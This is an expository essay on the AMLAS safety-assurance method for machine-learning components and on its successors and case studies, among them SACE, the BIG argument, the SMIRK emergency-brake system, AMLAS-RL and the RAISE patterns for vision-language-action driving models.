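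The groups behind the three approaches also had members in common, so they were not rivals. York's catalogue entry for the 2020 edition lists 18 authors, including Rob Alexander, who has worked at York, and Philippa Ryan, who worked on TIGARS and the Adelard templates. It also lists Rob Ashmore, Roger Rivett and Mark Sujan, who later reviewed the draft of AMLAS.

No argument connects the objectives, a weakness they share with York's Body of Knowledge. Words like "appropriately" also leave a lot to judgement. The working group accepted this so that the guidance would apply widely, and it expects developers to justify their interpretation.

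The group acknowledged that it had developed the objectives mainly from theory and that nobody had yet used them across an entire autonomous system. It had, however, checked them against other guidance, including the Body of Knowledge. SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) still leaves the lifecycle and the structure of the argument to the developer.

### What a sound component argument can miss

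Assumption A1.1 in AMLAS is that the allocated requirements are right, and the value of the whole argument depends on it. Suppose the hospital's safety engineers chose 98% because they knew that a radiologist would read every unflagged scan within two weeks. A manager later ends those readings to save money. The component, the data and the test results have not changed, and the component still meets its requirement, but as many as one urgent patient in 50 may now go without a diagnosis.

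AMLAS deals with this mainly by requiring the safety case for the whole system to contain a full argument and evidence for A1.1. It also gives some guidance on the inputs. The system's engineers should state how much risk is acceptable, and they can base this on a comparison with an existing system, established standards, or the views of experts and users. For a cancer screening system, the description of the environment must record how closely an independent clinician checks the results. A similar record at this hospital would give someone a chance to object to the manager's plan.

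Version 1 also requires the team to monitor its most important assumptions while the system is in use. This works well when a sensor can detect that an assumption no longer holds, as when a car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver at dusk. But a sensor can't detect that a manager has changed a rota. AMLAS makes it clear that somebody must be responsible for A1.1, but it gives little help to a hospital that has no competent safety process of its own.

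A second objection is that the stages depend on one another, so a mistake in one can spread to the rest. For example, metal implants can distort MRI images. If the hospital's data requirements don't mention patients with implants, such patients may be missing from the development, internal test and verification data, because all three sets have to meet the same requirements. The model could then pass every test. Testers are supposed to look for realistic ways to make the model fail, so one of them might think of implants and expose the problem, but dividing the argument into stages doesn't ensure that this will happen.

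Hawkins and colleagues answer this with a feedback loop that connects all six stages. They also require a safety analysis of the model's outputs. If this analysis reveals a new kind of failure, the system's engineers have to consider it and may change their assessment of a hazard. Information therefore passes from the component to the whole system as well as from the system to the component. Paterson and colleagues report that problems during the deployment of a prostate cancer system led to a review of the original hazard analysis.

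The loop is useful only once someone has found a problem. With Version 1, the team also has to work out for itself which parts of the argument a change affects, as the hospital did for its new scanner.

The third objection is that parts that are sound on their own can be dangerous together, as happened on a small scale with the golf cart. The deployment stage is meant to address this by requiring tests of the complete system in realistic scenarios, on the actual equipment wherever possible. One scenario with an object at a safe distance would probably have revealed the cart's needless stops.

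Several components that affect one another are harder to deal with. Suppose the hospital adds a second ML component, which schedules appointments and moves patients without a flag to the back of the queue whenever the clinic is full. Each component could have a complete AMLAS argument, but a patient whom the first wrongly leaves unflagged may wait months because of the second. The integration tests for either component might reveal this, but only if they included a full clinic and a missed case in the same scenario.

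In the TIGARS report, Bloomfield and colleagues discuss a more general form of this problem, citing the view that serious failures in complex systems increasingly come from ordinary variations that build up, without any single part breaking down. If that view is right, engineers will miss some dangers however carefully they examine each part, and a list of test scenarios will include only the combinations that somebody expected. AMLAS leaves the remaining dangers to the safety case for the whole system, and York published its detailed guidance on writing one only later.

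## How the choice has held up, 2022 to 2026

AMLAS relied on a separate safety case for the whole system. In July 2022 the York programme published guidance on how to write one, called Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE). The University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* (2022) describes SACE as the first methodology with a detailed process for building such a case.

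### Where AMLAS joins the system argument

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides safety assurance into eight stages. This version, 1.1, mainly changes the last stage, on verification. The top claim is that an autonomous system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". Engineers support it with one claim about the conditions they have planned for and another about what happens outside them.

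Engineers begin by describing where the system will work, in enough detail to expose dangers. For a robot that carries packages around an office, "walls" is too vague, because some sensors can't detect a translucent wall. The engineers then look for hazardous scenarios, which combine a situation with a decision that the system might make. For example, a self-driving car might approach a junction in fog and decide not to brake. The engineers specify how the system must behave to control these scenarios, and break that down into requirements on its parts.

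At each level of this breakdown, SACE calls for a confidence argument that the engineers have divided and allocated the requirements correctly. In AMLAS, this was only an assumption. A reviewer who asks why the detector must find stop signs from 80 metres away will see only the requirement in the AMLAS argument, but the SACE argument should contain the speeds and braking distances behind it.

SACE guides engineers as far as the requirements on subsystems and leaves individual components to other documents, which for machine learning still means AMLAS. Neither method gives much guidance on the step from subsystem to component, but engineers can set out the missing reasoning by repeating the SACE argument pattern at the component level.

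SACE also covers only one autonomous system at a time, and only the work that engineers do before the system enters service. It assumes that the company has an ordinary safety process and has agreed what "sufficiently safe" means. A hospital without a competent safety process would get more help from SACE than from AMLAS alone, but would still have to set up that process on its own.

### An ethics argument on top

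The Centre for Assuring Autonomy succeeded the programme at York in 2024, again with money from Lloyd's Register Foundation. The University of York now publishes AMLAS under the Centre's name.

Seven of the Centre's researchers added another level in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an argument that is "balanced, integrated and grounded". Four of the seven had written AMLAS. Another, Philippa Ryan, had worked on the Adelard templates, which started from the whole system.

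The top level of their argument is an ethics argument based on four principles from medical ethics: justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respecting people's autonomy. Its main claim is that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. Suppose a hospital's scan-reading system speeds up treatment for most patients but misses urgent cases more often in patients with metal implants. The hospital might meet its overall safety target and still have to explain why that group should bear the extra risk.

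One or more system arguments, based on SACE, support the ethics argument. AMLAS sits below them as the argument for a model with a specific purpose, and its scoping stage connects it to them. The component argument has kept its form, including all six stages, while York has built two more levels above it. In principle, a reader can now trace a number in a test up to a hazard and then to the people at risk.

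The paper illustrates the levels with examples from different projects, including a dressing robot and a satellite that detects wildfires. It doesn't follow one system from the ethics argument to the test data, so it doesn't show how much work the full structure would take, or whether the levels stay consistent when one changes. Habli and colleagues call for case studies of actual systems.

### A complete case for an emergency brake

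The evidence about the component level is better. Borg and colleagues believe they were the first to apply the whole of AMLAS without having helped to write it, although the York team gave them a workshop. Their emergency braking system, SMIRK, runs only in a simulator and is meant for rural roads. A radar detects objects ahead, and if the car is less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A filter then rejects detections that don't resemble the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone.

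The team used a workshop and ISO 21448, a car industry standard on whether the intended function is safe, to identify two system-level hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason. Borg and colleagues found that the standard and AMLAS worked well together, with the standard covering the system and AMLAS the evidence about the ML component. This supports York's decision to leave hazard analysis to each industry's own process.

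The team tested the finished model on 208,884 verification images:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network needed the filter to meet the limit on false detections, but the filter also rejected real pedestrians. In the internal tests, it barely raised the miss rate within 50 metres, from 0.28% to 0.31%. In the separate verification data, misses rose much more, and mostly among images of men. The number of missed images rose from 54 to 2,600 for men and from 74 to 87 for women. The model still met its requirement, but a carmaker would want to know about these misses and might not have found them without a separate verification stage.

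The last row has two limits because the paper gives two. The written requirement is that 99% of sequences be free of repeated misses, which allows 1% to fail, but the table of results uses a limit of 3%. The finished system failed on 2.3% of sequences, so it meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. One of the numbers may be a slip, but Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets every requirement. Dividing the argument into stages didn't prevent the mismatch, though it did leave a written requirement and a written result that a reader can compare.

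The team then ran 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians. The network detected the pedestrian at the first opportunity every time, but the car still hit two of them. In one case, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The car hardly slowed, which is surprising even given how little time it had, and the cause probably lies outside the detector. The argument about the component could be sound despite both collisions.

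Borg and colleagues' main complaint is that AMLAS leaves the details to its users. For example, they found no good way to specify what a simulated data set should contain besides pedestrians. A camera on a real road records dogs, bins and road signs without anyone planning it, but a simulator includes only what someone adds. They also had to train their own team in the performance measures. Many people found it confusing that a detector can find a pedestrian and still get a false positive because its box fits badly.

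The companies involved were so worried about liability that the project largely removed the records of who had contributed what. That makes it harder for an outsider to check the claim that the testers were independent of the developers.

### A hazard that appeared in use

A system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer provides some evidence of what happens to an AMLAS argument after deployment, which SMIRK could not show. Yan Jia, who co-wrote AMLAS, and her colleagues wrote a deployment safety case for the system in 2025. According to Paterson and colleagues, hazardous conditions that nobody had identified during design emerged while the system was in clinical trials and in clinical use.

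In Paterson and colleagues' example, the system correctly classifies a sample as cancerous but marks too little of the cancerous tissue on its map. A test that counts correct classifications would count this as a success. A doctor who relied on the map might underestimate how far the cancer had spread, though the example doesn't describe any harm to a patient.

Picardi and Habli had noticed a similar weak point in 2019, when they marked as undeveloped the claim that doctors would find the retinal system's tissue map useful. A map can add a hazard that requirements about the diagnosis alone won't cover.

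After the discovery, the team went back to the original hazard analysis, which feeds into the scoping stage. AMLAS is supposed to work this way, so the case is evidence that feedback from the last stage can reach the first. It is also evidence that a careful argument about a component can start from an incomplete list of hazards. One published example isn't enough to establish how often that happens, or how many such hazards go unnoticed.

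### The new deployment stage

Paterson and colleagues put more emphasis on life after deployment in the 2025 journal version. The first five stages are much as they were in version 1, but deployment is substantially different:

| | Version 1, 2021 | Journal version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the team checks | The model works in the complete system, in realistic scenarios | The model still works on its actual hardware and software |
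| What the team records | Test results and a log of expected errors | Assumptions, a check of the platform, a test plan and test results |
| Claim about later use | The component goes on meeting its requirements | The team manages any assumption that stops being true |

The assumptions log lists what must remain true for the argument to hold, such as the type of camera, the software libraries and the range of inputs the model will receive. In the stop-sign example, developers train the detector with one library, but the car's small computer needs a lighter one that stores the model's numbers less precisely. This may make the detector perform worse, so the team repeats the verification tests on the car's computer.

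This test is narrower than the one in version 1. Paterson and colleagues place system-level testing outside AMLAS and refer readers to SACE for it. York could restrict AMLAS more tightly to the component because it now had a separate method for the system. But a company that uses the 2025 version without SACE or a similar method could miss faults such as the golf cart's needless stops, which appeared only when the TIGARS researchers combined the parts.

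The new stage includes two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component's performance while it runs, so that the system can switch to a backup if necessary. Offline monitoring checks for changes in the surroundings or the organisation that make the requirements out of date. It would cover the hospital manager's decision to stop radiologists from reading unflagged scans, provided somebody was responsible for noticing such changes.

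Both are difficult in practice. Habli and colleagues point out that an image classifier's performance is hard to measure in service because nobody supplies the right answers. If a car drives past a stop sign without detecting it, the monitor may be unable to detect the error. Paterson and colleagues suggest using the assumptions log as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct, but the log contains only the assumptions that somebody thought of.

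Paterson and colleagues list monitoring among the method's open questions, along with how to justify the desired properties of data on safety grounds and how to define precise metrics for safety requirements. Their example of a stop-sign detector shows why metrics are a problem. The detector has three allocated requirements, which limit missed signs, false signs and errors in position. The team translates all three into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. Because the score combines all three, a detector could improve on false signs, get worse at finding real ones and keep the same score. Paterson and colleagues say the team must show that 0.90 is high enough to satisfy all three requirements, but they don't carry out that calculation.

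AMLAS still mainly covers supervised learning, not large language models. Paterson and colleagues list reinforcement learning, unsupervised learning and several newer techniques as future work.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards for good results, rather than from labelled examples. Researchers had already used AMLAS with one such system, which recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One danger was a sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. Habli and colleagues report that clinicians made large changes in 3% of cases, but the trained system would have made them in 35%.

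Guided by the learning stage of AMLAS, the researchers added a penalty to the loss function:

λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0).

The penalty is zero for changes of up to 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute and grows with any excess. The number λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the system's other aims. After retraining, the system recommended large changes less often, in 8% of cases. The example shows how a hazard to a patient can lead to a specific change in training. The fall was to be expected, since the researchers had trained the system to avoid large changes, and it doesn't show that more patients would survive.

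*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) then adapted the whole method to reinforcement learning. Hawkins and Simon Burton, who had moved to York, co-wrote it. The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, keeps the six stages and leaves scoping unchanged. Its list of deployment documents follows version 1 of AMLAS and includes operational scenarios and an error log, both of which the journal version had already dropped.

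The biggest change is in data management. An agent produces its own data by acting, usually in a simulator, so the team can't prepare fixed data sets for training, internal testing and verification. Instead, it writes a plan for each. The four desired properties of data remain, but their meanings change. Accuracy now means the simulator behaves like the real world, and balance means the agent explores widely and returns to situations where it needs more practice.

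This makes the stages harder to separate. The training plan should include the reward function, which determines what the agent learns to do, but the team designs that function in the next stage. Imrie and colleagues handle this by assuming, while they write the plan, that the reward shows only whether the agent is learning.

The component boundary also becomes less clear. Imrie and colleagues give the example of an agent that drives a wheeled vehicle to a destination while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in unsafe zones. Because the agent controls the whole vehicle, its requirements are the vehicle's requirements, and the researchers conclude that these need no translation.

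One of those requirements rules out collisions with the obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1". Imrie and colleagues presumably mean that the vehicle may collide on at most one mission in ten, but the wording is unclear. Teams can catch this kind of ambiguity when they translate a requirement into something developers can measure, so a team that skips the translation should still check the wording.

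### General-purpose models

Habli and colleagues moved further from AMLAS's staged form for general-purpose models, such as large language models. AMLAS starts from a defined environment, but developers usually build these models without one. The BIG argument therefore includes a separate argument for them, adapted from a proposal by other researchers, with the top claim that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model can't cause such an outcome or that controls sufficiently reduce the risk. The evidence comes largely from evaluations, audits and attempts to make the model misbehave.

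This version drops the six stages and the defined environment but keeps GSN, the reusable pattern and the requirement that developers define their terms, including "unacceptable". Habli and colleagues noted in 2025 that research on such arguments was at an early stage and still lacked independent scrutiny.

They also allow a purpose-specific argument to draw on a general-purpose one. If a hospital used a language model to summarise patient records, it could write an AMLAS-style argument about the summaries and rely on the developer's argument for the underlying model. But AMLAS requires an explanation of why the training data were suitable and how the developers chose the model, and a hospital that buys access to a language model may be unable to give either. Although it could test the summaries thoroughly, two of the six stages would depend on information that only the developer has.

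*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to models that drive cars. The researchers work at York University in Canada and the National Institute of Informatics in Japan, and have no connection to the University of York's Centre. The paper covers vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take in camera images and written instructions and produce driving actions. A passenger could give such a car a dangerous instruction, such as to reverse when someone is standing behind it.

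The RAISE method begins with a hazard analysis of the whole driving system. It adds a list of safe events, so the analysis also covers what should happen when the car follows a reasonable instruction. RAISE has two argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting suitable ones. It divides both by driving situation, such as changing lanes or stopping at an intersection, whereas AMLAS would divide the argument by stage of development.

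Organising the argument around driving situations suits a hazard that AMLAS was not designed for. Whether "turn left now" is dangerous depends on the traffic at that moment, and this structure makes the traffic hard to ignore. Yu and colleagues tried the method on SimLingo, a research system that drives in a simulator, but have not tested it on a road.

RAISE lacks some of what the stages provide, because its procedure has no separate steps for data, training or independent verification. The safety analyst builds the argument first and then searches the system's documents for evidence to support each of the lowest-level claims. In AMLAS, the team collects evidence while it develops the model and records the reason for each choice in the development log. An analyst who starts with a finished model can still run new tests, but may never find out why the developers left out certain training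 data if nobody wrote down the reason.
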